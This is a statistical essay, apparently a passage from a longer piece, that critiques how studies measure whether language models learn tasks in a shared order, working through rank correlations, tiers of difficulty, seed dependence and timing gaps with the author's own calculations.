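With about a hundred tasks, any ρ above roughly 0.2 is significant. Liu and colleagues, in their appendix, dated emergence at half of each model's best accuracy. The largest Pythia model and OLMo-2 13B then had a ρ of only 0.304 over 100 tasks (p = 0.002), and Amber and OLMo-2 13B had a ρ of 0.279 over 105 tasks (p = 0.004).

A ρ of 0.304 is weak agreement. If the data are roughly normal and have few ties, it corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.21, which means that about 60% of task pairs are in the same order in both models, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.11 to 0.48 (own calculation). An evaluator who used one model's order to predict the other's would often be wrong, even though the relation is almost certainly real.

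In their main comparison, which uses the absolute 80% threshold, Liu and colleagues report that all 45 correlations have p-values below 10⁻⁷ and remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results are less impressive than they sound, because with 91 tasks any ρ above about 0.52 has a p-value that small. A ρ of about 0.34 would survive the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the 45 tests (own calculation). The lowest observed ρ, 0.64, is much better evidence of a shared order than any of the p-values.

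The null hypothesis is also weak. Liu and colleagues formally predict that the correlation will be "significantly higher than chance". This prediction would fail only if a model were as likely to learn three-step arithmetic before copying as after it, which few people would expect of any language model. When the tasks differ this much, researchers can be nearly certain in advance that enough of them will produce a significant result, so the result adds little to what they already believed. A more demanding null hypothesis would be that no agreement remains after accounting for differences in difficulty.

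SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* cautions against treating a small p-value as evidence of a large effect, or a large p-value as evidence that two quantities are unrelated.

### Leaving tasks out

A single task can have a large influence on ρ when there are few of them. Suppose that two models learn some tasks in unrelated orders, with a ρ of exactly 0, and that the researcher adds one more task, which both models learn last. Σd² stays the same, but the denominator of the shortcut formula grows. With n tasks in total, the new ρ is

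ρ = 3/(n + 1)

That is 0.5 for five tasks, 0.33 for eight and 0.03 for a hundred. The opposite can happen too, as in the earlier example where moving one of eight tasks lowered ρ from 1 to 0.33.

A leave-one-out check reveals both problems. The researcher removes each task in turn, ranks the rest again and recomputes ρ. If removing one task changes the result a lot, the researcher should name that task and look at its accuracy curves. For Billa's smallest and largest models, the eight values of ρ lie between 0.93 and 0.96 (own calculation), so no single task accounts for their agreement.

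Removing a whole group is often more revealing. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) ranked 12 language models by how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff, and then by how well they forecast the effects of 33 real changes in organisations. The two rankings had a ρ of 0.92. Leaving out any one model never lowered ρ below 0.90, but leaving out the two real changes that came from one US bank lowered it to 0.73.

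The p-value did not reflect this. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles gave p = 0.0002 because it treated each model's place in the rankings as known, although some places were close to arbitrary. Five models in the middle had nearly the same score on the real changes, and a separate test of whether the 12 models differed at all on these changes gave p = 0.07. Siddiqui and Perera also repeatedly drew new sets of changes at random from the original 33 and got a 95% interval for ρ of 0.50 to 0.92.

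In a study of learning order, the tasks correspond to the 12 models and the test items behind each emergence time correspond to the 33 changes, so researchers can run the check at both levels. To see how much ρ changes, they can drop individual tasks or whole families, such as every task that involves translation, and they can resample the items within each task and recalculate the emergence times. Resampling needs no further training or testing if they have saved the model's answer to every item at every checkpoint.

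## Can more models or seeds make up for having few tasks?

More models or seeds can't make up for having few tasks if the question is how closely two learning orders match. More seeds show whether a model's order is stable, and more model families show whether other models share it. But every comparison between two orders still uses the same few tasks, and with three tasks even a perfect match is weak evidence, however many models produce it.

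### Three stages of grammar in children and models

Evanson and colleagues asked whether their 48 copies of GPT-2 learn grammar in the same order as children. They took the children's order from a 2021 study by Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi, who looked for 11 grammatical phenomena in the spontaneous speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months and grouped the phenomena into three stages. Evanson and colleagues found that only one phenomenon in each stage had a good equivalent among their probes.

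| Stage | What children start to say | What the models are tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences, such as "The boy sang" | The right verb form in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Questions, such as "What sound does a cow make?" | The right verb form in a question |
| 3 | Relative clauses, such as "The boy that I saw sang" | The right verb form across a relative clause |

Forty-six of the 48 copies learned the three probes in the children's order. Three probes have six possible orders, so Evanson and colleagues give the chance level as (1/3!)^46, or 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

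That number is the probability that 46 particular copies all match. The probability that at least 46 of 48 match is about 1.3 × 10⁻³³ (own calculation), which is still negligible. The bigger problem is that both figures assume each copy's order is an independent random draw. The copies share a design and a training text, and if these fix the order, nearly all the copies will follow it. There is then only one draw, with a one in six chance of matching the children's order by luck.

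Suppose that training produces one typical order and that each copy follows it with some high probability. The observed result is then about six times as likely if the typical order must match the children's as it is if the typical order is equally likely to be any of the six. Training a thousand more copies would leave that factor at six. Even six overstates the evidence, because few people would have expected a model to master relative clauses before simple sentences.

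The copies also share any bias in the measurement. Evanson and colleagues counted a probe as learned at 55% accuracy for the comparison with children, but used a relative threshold to rank 64 probes. Under the relative threshold, a probe of verb forms in simple sentences was among the last that the copies learned, and they suspect that the threshold is the reason. If a definition of learning places one probe too early or too late, it will tend to do so in all 48 copies, so agreement between them will not reveal the error.

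### What the 48 copies do show

The calculation does show that the order of these three probes didn't depend on the starting weights or the order of the training data. If it had, the copies would have spread over several of the six possible orders, but they didn't.

Evanson and colleagues also limit the similarity with children to "this subset of language abilities". They note that they tested one design on one text, and that the children spoke freely while the models chose between two sentences.

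They also report that the copies' success at stage three seems to come from a shortcut, matching the verb to the nearest noun. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can pick "is" by matching the verb to either the subject, "cat", or the nearest noun, "lady", because both are singular. When the two nouns differ in number, only matching the verb to the subject works. On such sentences the copies never rose above chance at stage three and barely reached chance at stage two, whereas a larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75%. The copies' third stage is therefore a different ability from the one the children acquired third.

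Other evidence confirms that models trained with different seeds are nearly copies of one another. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 grammar conditions, using a learning score from 0 to 1, and found a median gap of only 0.02 between the best and worst seed. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, trained hundreds of GPT-2 models with different seeds and different samples of text. The models varied far less than children do in how steeply their word knowledge grows with experience, so a set of seeds is a poor substitute for the same number of children.

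Seeds still help show which parts of an order are stable. Billa trained each of the six model sizes with three seeds, and when a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. At the middle difficulty, the models in Billa's main runs always learned modular arithmetic and multiplication within 500 steps of each other, so another seed could easily reverse their order.

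### How much an extra seed is worth

The value of extra seeds can be compared directly with the value of extra tasks. Suppose that researchers knew the children's order for all 64 probes and that it was unrelated to the models' order. The average ρ between the children and the models would then vary around 0 by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(W/(n − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and W is Kendall's coefficient of concordance among the models. With one model, W is 1. More models reduce the standard deviation only as far as they disagree with one another, because models with similar orders match or miss the children's order together.

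W is 0.748 for 48 copies with a mean correlation of 0.743 between them. The standard deviation falls from 0.126 for one copy to 0.109 for all 48. Testing one copy on 85 probes would give the same standard deviation, so training 47 more models helps about as much as writing 21 more probes. No number of copies could help more than 22 extra probes would (own calculation).

Extra tasks help even more when there are only three. Suppose the models had equivalents for all 11 of the children's phenomena and learned all the stage-one phenomena first, then all of stage two, then all of stage three. A random order would do this one time in 11,550 (own calculation). That assumes the phenomena are unrelated, which is doubtful within a stage, but the test is still much more demanding than one with three tasks, which a random order passes one time in six.

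Studies of vocabulary have many more items, but their results are less encouraging. Ficarra and colleagues used only three seeds per training text but compared the models with children on about 260 to 300 words. Across nine measures of word knowledge and three training texts, no correlation between models' and children's ages of acquisition was stronger than 0.31. With 260 independent words, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.42 (own calculation), so the data rule out close agreement. The models tended to learn frequent words first, while children tended to learn concrete words first.

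*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the order in which models learn words did not improve predictions of when children learn them, once the predictions accounted for word frequency, concreteness and word class. These results concern words, so they don't contradict a match in grammar, but they show that we can learn much more from a few models when there are hundreds of items.

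### Forty-five pairs from ten models

Liu and colleagues report 45 significant correlations between ten models. These correlations come from only ten learning orders, and each order is used in nine of them. If a fault in one model's checkpoints shifted its emergence times, nine correlations would change.

The correlations also constrain one another. Since Spearman's ρ is an ordinary correlation of ranks, two models that both agree closely with a third can't disagree much with each other. For models A, B and C tested on the same tasks,

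ρ(B, C) ≥ ρ(A, B) × ρ(A, C) − √((1 − ρ(A, B)²)(1 − ρ(A, C)²))

Amber has a ρ of 0.82 with OLMo-2 13B and 0.77 with Pythia 410M, so the ρ between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M must be at least 0.27. It is 0.64. Of the 36 pairs that don't include Amber, this pair has the lowest such minimum, and even a ρ of 0.27 has a p-value of about 0.01 with 91 independent tasks. Amber's nine correlations therefore guaranteed that the other 36 would be significant at the 5% level (own calculation, assuming the same tasks for every pair).

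Leaving out models is more informative, and it shows that no single family is responsible for the agreement. The mean ρ is 0.81 with all models and stays between 0.80 and 0.83 when any single model is dropped. It rises to 0.86 without the four Pythia models, and is 0.82 without the four OLMo models and 0.80 without Amber and Crystal (own calculation).

### Tasks can be near-copies too

Adding tasks helps less if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Liu and colleagues built their 38 composite tasks from a handful of operations, such as translating, forming plurals, changing case and reversing. Twenty-two of the composites include a translation. Of all 91 tasks, simple and composite, 13 involve French. A model that saw little French in training would probably be late on all 13, so the correlation would include 13 results that mostly reflect one fact about the training data.

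Survey statisticians have a standard formula for such cases. If n tasks fall into families of k tasks each, their effective number is

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between what two tasks of the same family contribute to the result. For example, 100 tasks in families of ten are worth only 25 independent tasks if r is one third.

For a ρ of 0.81, this widens the 95% interval from 0.72–0.88 with 100 independent tasks to 0.57–0.92 with 25 (own calculation). The two orders are still almost certainly related, but the strength of the relation is much less certain. It also becomes harder to tell whether some pairs of models agree more than others. With 25 effective tasks, even the intervals for Liu and colleagues' lowest and highest correlations, 0.64 and 0.93, just overlap. Nobody has measured how dependent their tasks are, so 25 is only an illustration.

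The first version of Billa's paper has 120 cases of a model learning a task at some difficulty level. Billa estimates that these are worth about 40 independent cases, because the three difficulty levels of a task are related. The current version has 144 combinations of task, difficulty level and model size, which Billa estimates are worth about 48 independent ones, or eight tasks times six model sizes. Even 48 is too high for a comparison of learning orders, because there are only eight different tasks and the six model sizes share a design and the same kind of training data.

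The same caution applies to another of Billa's results. In all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal activity uses reached its low point before the model learned the task. These combinations cover only three hard tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether a fourth would behave the same way. Billa did find the pattern on one further task, in a Pythia model, and calls for tests on more tasks.

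### Allowing for related tasks and models

Researchers can build the dependence between tasks into the confidence interval by resampling whole families:

1. Sort the tasks into families before looking at the results, for example by language or by operation.
2. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and keep all the tasks of each family drawn.
3. Rank the tasks again in both models and recompute ρ.
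4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Composite tasks belong to more than one family. For example, reversing a French translation involves both French and reversing. The simplest solution is to run the procedure once with each grouping and report the wider interval.

A simpler variant leaves out one family at a time. Billa tests eight tasks at three difficulty levels, and ρ between the smallest and largest models is 0.80 over all 24 task versions. This is lower than the 0.95 for the middle level alone, mainly because the easy versions of different tasks emerge close together and swap order between the two models. The table shows how ρ changes when all three versions of a task are removed (own calculation from Billa's table).

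| Task left out | ρ over the other 21 versions |
|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 0.72 |
| Addition | 0.72 |
| Multiplication | 0.77 |
| Compare two numbers | 0.79 |
| Sort | 0.82 |
| Copy | 0.83 |
| Reverse | 0.84 |
| Parity | 0.87 |

The standard error is calculated by converting these eight values to Fisher's z, adding up their squared deviations from their mean, multiplying by 7/8 and taking the square root. The result is 0.36, compared with 0.25 if the 24 versions were independent. This widens the 95% interval for ρ from 0.54–0.92 to 0.37–0.95, which is about as wide as it would be with 13 independent tasks. The standard error is itself a rough estimate because there are only eight families.

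Reporting results by family shows where two models' learning orders differ, which a single ρ does not. In this example, the overall ρ is 0.80, but the ρ between the two models' median emergence times for the eight tasks is 0.98. The models therefore learn the eight tasks in almost the same order, and most of the difference is in how individual versions of different tasks interleave.

Related models require a different permutation test. To test whether a group of them shares an order with children, or with another group of models, the researcher should apply the same shuffle of the task labels to every model in the group. This breaks any link with the outside order but keeps the models' agreement with one another. The three probes can be labeled in only six ways. The original labels give 46 matches with the children, and each of the other five labelings gives at most two, so p = 1/6. If the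 tasks are also related, the researcher can shuffle whole families of equal size instead of single tasks.

Evanson and colleagues used another shuffle to test whether their copies share an order on the 64 probes. They shuffled one copy's ranks in each pair, recomputed the mean correlation, and repeated this 1,000 times. This is reasonable for their question because the null hypothesis is that the copies' orders are unrelated, but it would be the wrong test for a match with children.

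Reanalysis cannot make similar models independent, so a claim that language models in general share a learning order needs models with different training data and different designs. Liu and colleagues' model families were trained on largely different data, but all ten models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Evanson and colleagues say an important next step is to test whether their own result holds for other designs and training texts.

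## Could a high correlation only mean that easy tasks come before hard ones?

A high correlation could mean little more than that easy tasks come before hard ones. If two models both learn the same easy half of the tasks first, but learn the tasks within each half in unrelated orders, their expected ρ is 0.75. The mean of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found could therefore reflect a very coarse shared order, or a detailed one that the tests measured imperfectly. To tell which, researchers have to compare the order in which models learn tasks of broadly similar difficulty.

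### How much correlation the tiers produce

Suppose that two models both learn every task in the first tier before any task in the second, and so on, but that their orders within each tier are unrelated. Divide the ranks by the number of tasks, so that they run from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 1/12. A tier with a share f of the tasks occupies a stretch of length f, so the ranks inside it have a variance of f²/12. Averaged over all tasks, the variance within tiers is Σf³/12. Unrelated orders within tiers add nothing to the covariance on average, so only the remaining variance, between tiers, counts:

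expected ρ = 1 − Σf³

With k tiers of equal size, each f is 1/k, and the formula becomes 1 − 1/k². If the two models' orders within each tier have a correlation of w instead of 0, it becomes 1 − (1 − w)/k². For Kendall's τ, 1/k of all pairs fall within a tier and cancel out on average, so the expected τ is 1 − 1/k.

| Equal tiers | Expected ρ, random order within tiers | ρ, within-tier correlation 0.5 | ρ, reverse order within tiers | Expected τ, random order within tiers |
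|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If tasks fall into three difficulty tiers that both models learn in the same order, the models could learn the tasks within each tier in exactly opposite orders and still have a ρ of 0.78 (own calculation, for many tasks). Tasks that never emerge act as an extreme last tier, in which the tasks are tied instead of randomly ordered.

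For a small number of tasks n, with m tasks in each tier, the exact formula is 1 − (m² − 1)/(n² − 1). Four easy and four hard tasks give 1 − 15/63 = 0.76. The mean ranks of the two tiers are 2.5 and 6.5, each 2 away from the overall mean of 4.5. In the Pearson formula, the difference between tiers therefore contributes 8 × 2² = 32 of the total sum of squared deviations, which is 42, and 32/42 = 0.76.

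In this example, ρ can fall anywhere between 0.52 and 1 depending on the chance order of tasks within each tier, and it is at least 0.88 about one time in seven. With eight tasks, the standard permutation test requires a ρ of at least 0.738 for significance, and 63% of the possible within-tier orders reach it (own calculation). Two models that share only a division into easy and hard tasks are therefore more likely than not to show a significant correlation.

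### What a ρ of 0.81 leaves open

Solving ρ = 1 − 1/k² for k gives the number of equal tiers that would produce a given ρ if two models agreed on each task's tier but not at all on the order within tiers. A ρ of 0.81 corresponds to 2.3 tiers. The lowest value that Liu and colleagues found, 0.64, corresponds to 1.7, and the highest, 0.93, to 3.8 (own calculation). Two models that agree perfectly on almost four tiers agree on a fair amount of detail in the order, so the coarse explanation is less convincing for the larger OLMo models than for the average pair.

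The study's tasks fall into two obvious tiers, 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. If two models learned all the simple tasks first, but in random order within each tier, the expected ρ would be 0.73. A within-tier correlation of only 0.30 would raise it to 0.81 (own calculation). The real models didn't follow this split exactly, since some composite tasks emerged before one of their components. The calculation therefore shows how little agreement within tiers a ρ of 0.81 requires, but doesn't measure how much the real models agree.

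Liu and colleagues hypothesize that models share a detailed order of skills as well as a tendency to learn simple ones first. However, they test whether the observed correlation is higher than chance, and it would be even if models shared only the tendency to learn simple tasks before complex ones. They don't report correlations within complexity tiers.

A ρ of 0.81 also doesn't prove that models share only a rough order from easy to hard. Two models could learn 91 tasks in exactly the same order and still show a correlation of about 0.81, if the estimates of when each model learned each task had a reliability of 0.81. There is some evidence that models share a more detailed order. Evanson and colleagues' copies of GPT-2 agreed at 0.743 on average, even though the probes mostly test grammar and so span a narrow range of skills. Models from different developers may agree less.

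### A study that tested within tiers

The first version of Billa's paper tests this problem most directly. It examines whether a measurement taken very early in training predicts the order in which the same model will learn its tasks, rather than comparing the learning orders of two models. Difficulty tiers can produce a correlation in either case, so the same checks apply.

For that version, Billa trained models of five sizes on the eight algorithmic tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Copying, for example, involves three, five or eight tokens, and multiplication goes from two one-digit numbers to two two-digit numbers. Every training batch drew evenly from all 24 combinations, so a model can't learn copying before multiplication merely because it sees more copying. Billa tested each model at about 206 checkpoints, using 1,000 examples of every combination each time. A task counted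 as learned when accuracy exceeded 10% at five checkpoints in a row.

The early measurement is called RankMe, and it estimates how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively uses on a set of examples. It is 2 if the activity spreads equally over two directions, and higher if it spreads over more. Billa calculated it from the last layer's activity on 200 examples of each task:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

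Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, where a direction's strength is its singular value in the activity matrix.

RankMe fell sharply for every task within about the first 200 training steps and later recovered. Its lowest value, which Billa calls the collapse floor, depended on the task. Averaged over the five sizes, it was 2.1 for modular arithmetic, 3.9 for addition, 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting. A floor near 2 makes sense for modular arithmetic, because remainders wrap around in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a circle fits into two dimensions.

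The floors correlated with the order in which a model learned the tasks, with ρ between 0.57 and 0.90 depending on the model's size. On its own, a ρ near 0.90 would look like a successful forecast made after 200 steps of training. Billa then checked which pairs of tasks the floors put in the right order.

| Pairs of tasks | Share in the right order |
|---|---|
| One easy task and one hard task | 88% |
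| Two hard tasks | 78% |
| Two easy tasks | 27% |
| Pairs whose order reverses between model sizes | 26% |

Guessing would order half of the pairs within a tier correctly. The measure distinguishes easy from hard tasks well, but anyone who reads the task descriptions would also expect copying to come before multiplication. Billa therefore calls the difficulty ranking in RankMe "largely redundant with what task definitions already reveal".

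The last row is a stricter test than the others. A model of one size might learn addition before modular arithmetic, while a model of another size learns them in the opposite order. A predictor that reflects only difficulty gives the same order for both models, so it can't predict the reversal. RankMe is measured separately in each model, so it could in principle predict the reversal, but it predicted the direction only 26% of the time.

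### How far to trust these percentages

The 27% for easy tasks may be due as much to how these tasks were dated as to RankMe, because there was hardly any order to predict. In the first version's main table, 13 of the 30 pairs of easy tasks tie, and 11 of the other 17 differ by 100 steps, the interval between neighbouring checkpoints (own calculation).

The 78% for hard tasks is also puzzling. Billa attributes most of it to sorting being the easiest of the four tasks and multiplication the hardest, but these two have the highest average floors, so the averages alone don't place them at opposite ends. The floors in individual models may differ from the averages, but the figure still deserves some caution.

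Another problem is that the tiers come partly from the results. In the first version, hard tasks are those that take more than 1,000 steps to learn. Parity stayed in the easy group because the larger models learned it early, even though the smallest model needed 19,000 steps to learn parity's hardest level. If researchers sort tasks by when models learn them, "easy tasks come before hard ones" is nearly true by definition. To test whether the task definitions already reveal the tiers, someone would have to draw up the tiers from those definitions.

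Sorting shows that this would not have been trivial. It is one of four hard tasks in the first version, but the current version, which adds a sixth model size and more seeds, counts only addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. At the middle level, the listed times for sorting fell from 4,000–9,000 steps to 500–1,100. The accuracy threshold rose from 10% to 50%, which by itself would make the times later, so something else about the training or testing must also have changed. The percentages in the table above are for the old tiers, not the new ones.

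In the current version, the low point always came before the model learned a hard task. In the first version, it did so for 75% to 100% of hard tasks, depending on model size. This improvement doesn't support the forecast of the order, because an event in the first few hundred steps will precede any task that takes thousands of steps to learn, regardless of which task the model learns next.

Billa also measured RankMe in Pythia models on seven sets of prompts, covering skills from grammar to arithmetic. The seven final values ranked in the same order in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters (ρ = 1). But changes in RankMe did not consistently come before changes in ability on the individual sets.

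### Eight tasks in two models

The emergence times in Billa's tables can also be used to compare models, which is the comparison that matters for a shared learning order. In the first version, the orders of the smallest and largest models at the middle difficulty level have a ρ of 0.87, as calculated earlier. The largest model learned all four easy tasks at step 200, so the order of those tasks can't be compared. The smallest model learned the four hard tasks in the order addition, sorting, modular arithmetic, multiplication, while the largest learned them in the order sorting, modular arithmetic, addition, multiplication. Two tasks move by one place and one moves by two, so Σd² = 6 and ρ for the hard tasks is 1 − 36/60 = 0.40.

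This disagreement has little effect on the overall coefficient. With everything else unchanged, the coefficient would be 0.94 if the two models had learned the hard tasks in the same order, 0.82 on average if their orders were unrelated, and 0.69 if they were opposite (own calculation). The observed 0.87 is only 0.05 above the 0.82 that the tiers and ties produce by themselves.

The 0.40 is almost no evidence for or against the models sharing an order among hard tasks, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four tasks agree at least that well with a given order.

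The current version gives a different result. Its smallest and largest models have a ρ of 0.95 on the eight tasks, while the new tiers of five easy and three hard tasks would produce an average of 0.72 if the order within each tier were random. Of the ten pairs of easy tasks, one is tied, and the models agree on the order of eight of the other nine. They also agree on two of the three pairs of hard tasks. Shuffling the tasks only within their tiers gives 5! × 3! = 720 arrangements. Of these, 12 have a ρ at least as high as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.017 (own calculation).

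This is some evidence that the two models share more than the division into easy and hard tasks, but it is fragile. Both models learned the number-comparison task first, and it is the one task where guessing comes within a percentage point of the 50% threshold. Any resulting bias would affect both models alike. Without that task, the p-value rises to 0.083 (own calculation).

All six models in the current version can be compared on the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). Over the 15 pairs of models, 31 of the 40 untied comparisons of task order agree (own calculation). Every disagreement is about modular arithmetic and multiplication, which three models learned in one order and three in the other. All six models learned addition before modular arithmetic. This breakdown is more useful than a single coefficient for predicting a seventh model's order.

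### Measuring agreement within tiers

The most transparent remedy is to report agreement within difficulty tiers alongside the overall coefficient. Researchers would assign tasks to tiers before looking at any emergence times, then report the share of untied pairs that the models learn in the same order, both within each tier and between tiers. A permutation test that shuffles tasks only within tiers replaces the null hypothesis that the orders are unrelated with a more demanding one, that the models agree only on the tiers.

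Testing for agreement within difficulty tiers takes more tasks than testing for it overall. Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks make three tiers of about 30. With 30 independent tasks, a within-tier ρ of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.74 (own calculation, from Bonett and Wright's formula). That is enough tasks to detect moderate agreement within tiers, if the tasks are varied enough and most of them emerge.

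Within-tier correlations are usually lower than overall ones, even when the shared order is detailed, because a tier covers a narrower range of difficulty. Suppose two models' emergence times are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.82, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.81. Among the tasks in the first half of one model's order, the Pearson correlation is 0.66 (own calculation). A drop of that size doesn't suggest that the shared order is coarse, though a within-tier correlation near 0 would.

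### Controlling for a difficulty rating

Difficulty doesn't always come in neat tiers, and a partial rank correlation can use a finer rating. It estimates how strongly two models' orders agree once the part that each shares with the rating is gone:

partial ρ = (ρ_AB − ρ_AD × ρ_BD) / √((1 − ρ_AD²)(1 − ρ_BD²))

A and B are the two models' learning orders, and D is the order of the tasks by rated difficulty. In the next table, the overall ρ between A and B is 0.81, and D is assumed to correlate equally with both (own calculation).

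| Correlation of the rating with each model's order | Partial ρ between the models |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

A difficulty rating that correlated at 0.9 with both models' learning orders would explain all of their agreement, while one that correlated at 0.5 would explain very little. Nobody has published such ratings for the 91 tasks, so we don't know which row of the table applies.

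For the eight-task example, using the tier as the rating, the partial correlation is 0.29 for the first version of Billa's paper and 0.83 for the current one (own calculation).

Controlling for an imprecise difficulty rating removes only part of the effect of difficulty. Suppose that difficulty fully explains why two models agree, and that each model's order and the researcher's rating each correlate at 0.9 with true difficulty. The models then correlate at 0.81 with each other and with the rating. After controlling for the rating, the partial correlation between the models is still 0.45, even though difficulty is all they share (own calculation). A positive partial correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a detailed order than it appears, unless the rating is very good.

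The opposite mistake is to build the rating from the learning orders, for example by averaging the emergence times of all the models. Controlling for such a rating removes the shared order that the researcher is looking for, because the rating contains it. The rating has to be based on the tasks themselves and made before the test.

It is less clear what a difficulty rating should include. Liu and colleagues remark that notions of simplicity are often underspecified, and that the ones used for mathematical functions can't quantify the complexity of a task. Practical candidates are the number of chained operations, the length of the answer, the chance of guessing it, and frequency in the training text. Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them. Two models trained on similar text could share an order for that reason alone, and a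 rating based only on the number of operations wouldn't account for that.

### Comparing with a difficulty-only forecast

The same rating can serve as a baseline. A researcher would predict a new model's learning order once from the rating alone and once from the average order of other models, then correlate each prediction with the order the new model actually follows. If the correlation is 0.85 using the other models and 0.82 using the rating, testing all those checkpoints has added very little. If the correlation using the rating is only 0.5, the models have something in common that the rating doesn't capture.

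This comparison suits practical questions better than a partial correlation because it shows how much a developer gains from measuring earlier models. It also needs no assumption about how precise the rating is. A poor rating makes a poor forecast, and the researcher can try to improve the rating.

### Scoring only the pairs in doubt

Most pairs in a varied set of tasks have an obvious order, such as copying before three-step arithmetic. To exclude these pairs, a researcher can ask several people to predict the order of each pair before the test, then set aside the pairs on which they confidently agree. If two models learn only 50% of the remaining pairs in the same order, one model's order doesn't help predict the other's when the order isn't obvious.

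Pairs that reverse between models are natural candidates, but the researcher must identify them using models other than the ones being compared. If the researcher chose the pairs on which A and B disagree, A and B would score zero by construction.

The reversal should also be larger than the variation between seeds. At the hardest level in the current version of Billa's paper, the models with 405,000 and 7.4 million parameters learned addition before modular arithmetic, and the other four sizes did the reverse. This difference may be due to chance rather than size, because the smallest model learned the two tasks in the opposite order in what appears to be its second run. No predictor could reliably get the order right for a pair that changes places by chance, so a low score on such a pair would not count against a shared order.

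### When a coarse order is enough

Even a coarse shared learning order is a finding, because models could have disagreed about the tiers too. For example, Hacohen and colleagues built artificial image classes that networks learned in different orders. The tiers that models share may also differ from the ones people would draw up, as with whole-number powers, which models learn early but schools teach in sixth grade. If a study fixed the tiers in advance and found that ten models from four families learned them in that order, we would learn something about training.

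A coarse order is also enough for some uses, such as monitoring training runs, a use Liu and colleagues suggest. A model that translates well but still can't copy a string probably has a fault in its data or its tests, and the tiers alone are enough to notice this. An evaluator who wants to save money by running the most expensive tests only after a model passes the basic ones also needs only the tiers.

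A high overall ρ doesn't show which of two similarly difficult abilities a model will learn first. An evaluator who hopes that one advanced skill will give warning of another needs to know the order among the hardest tasks, and the overall ρ provides almost no information about that. The claim that composite tasks follow their components has the same problem. Giving the "-ing" form of a verb and giving that form in capitals are close in difficulty, so a correlation over 91 varied tasks can't settle whether one reliably precedes the other.

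## When does a high correlation hide large differences in timing?

A high rank correlation can hide timing differences of any size, because ρ depends only on the order in which each model learned the tasks. If there are many tasks, ρ can stay high even when one task moves from one end of the order to the other. Anyone who wants to know when a model will learn something, or how long one ability appears before another, needs the emergence times.

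### Stretching time

Changing a model's emergence times doesn't affect ρ as long as their order stays the same. For example, ρ wouldn't change if one model's times all doubled, or were squeezed into the last tenth of training, while the other model's times stayed fixed.

Suppose that models A and B learn five tasks at these times, in billions of tokens:

| Task | Model A | Model B | B's time divided by A's |
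|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 110 | 5.5 |
| Third | 40 | 120 | 3 |
| Fourth | 80 | 130 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 160 | 140 | 0.9 |

Both models learn the tasks in the same order, so ρ is 1. But model B takes ten times as long as model A to learn the first task, and learns the fifth sooner. The gap between the fourth and fifth tasks is 80 billion tokens in A and 10 billion in B.

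If the fifth task is a dangerous ability and the fourth is supposed to give warning of it, the gap between them determines how much warning evaluators get. If training runs at 500 billion tokens a day, for example, the warning would come almost four hours ahead in model A and about half an hour ahead in model B. An evaluator who tests B every 20 billion tokens, at 120 billion and then at 140 billion, would first find both abilities in the same test.

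### One task far out of place

Now suppose that two models learn n tasks in the same order, except that the task one model learns first is the last one the other learns. That task moves n − 1 places, and each of the other n − 1 tasks moves one place to make room. So Σd² = (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1), and the shortcut formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6n(n − 1)/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6/(n + 1)

Kendall's τ behaves similarly. The displaced task is discordant with each of the other n − 1 tasks, which gives τ = 1 − 4/n.

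| Tasks | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

If two models learn five tasks in the same order, except that one model learns the other's first task last, ρ is 0. With a hundred tasks, the same difference leaves ρ at about 0.94, slightly higher than 0.93, the highest value in Liu and colleagues' main comparison.

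Smaller moves are even harder to notice. Moving one task by k places lowers ρ by 6k(k + 1)/(n(n² − 1)). If one of 91 tasks moves 45 places, ρ falls by only 0.016 (own calculation). Repeating a training run with another seed would probably change ρ by more than that. A large and varied set of tasks is right for measuring overall agreement, but the resulting coefficient is almost useless for checking a single ability.

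At the hardest level in the first version of Billa's paper, the smallest model learned parity at step 19,000 and the next larger one at step 800, a ratio of 24. The orders in which the two models learned the eight tasks still have a ρ of about 0.78 (own calculation), which is significant in a permutation test. ρ would be the same if parity had taken even longer, as long as its place in the order didn't change.

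Billa treats this result as an outlier and suggests that a two-layer model has too little capacity to track eight bits. The revised table makes that explanation doubtful. In it, the smallest model learns the same task at step 1,600 and the next smallest at step 800, and ρ is 0.93 (own calculation). An apparent second run of the smallest model learned it at step 1,000.

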